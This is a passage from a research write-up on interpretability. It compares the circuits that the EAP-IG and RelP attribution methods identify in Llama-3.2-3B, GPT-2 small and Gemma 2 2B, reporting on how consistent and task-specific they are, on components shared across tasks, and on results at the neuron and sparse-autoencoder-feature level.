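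The circuits were consistent. In the median case, 89 percent of the components EAP-IG selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, as did 78 percent of those RelP selected. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Mean ablation gave similar results, so the arbitrary choice of zero is not the main explanation for the lack of specificity.

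In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, half of all the MLPs in the model. The other three were attention heads. One of them, L4H10, mainly attends to the start-of-text token, and the other two attend to whatever tokens matter for the task. This count alone does not show whether MLP0 or its neighbours are among the 14. The evidence from GPT-2 small is more direct, since Hanna and colleagues report that the connection from the embeddings to MLP0 is often crucial when a circuit for one task is tested on another.

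A single module of this kind could make a circuit look unspecific. If MLP0 is in every circuit, zeroing any one circuit will ruin performance on every task, even if the other components are specialised. Li and Subramani tested for this by removing only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. For the addition circuit, this eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, removing the unshared components did about as much damage to other tasks as to the circuit's own task, or more. The overlap therefore hides a specialised mechanism in one of the six tasks.

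The choice of estimator affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Both methods selected components mostly from later layers, but EAP-IG selected more from earlier layers than RelP did.

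One possible reason is that Li and Subramani's version of RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses the effect of a component that matters only because it directs a later head's attention. The previous-token heads in the induction circuit and several early heads in the IOI circuit work this way. This version of RelP also uses the gradient from the corrupted run alone, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the line between the clean and corrupted runs. A component's absence from a circuit found with this version of RelP is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

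Dividing the MLPs into single neurons reversed the pattern. Zeroing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than zeroing those of other tasks, except on IOI, where zeroing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 percent of each example's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific to the task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.
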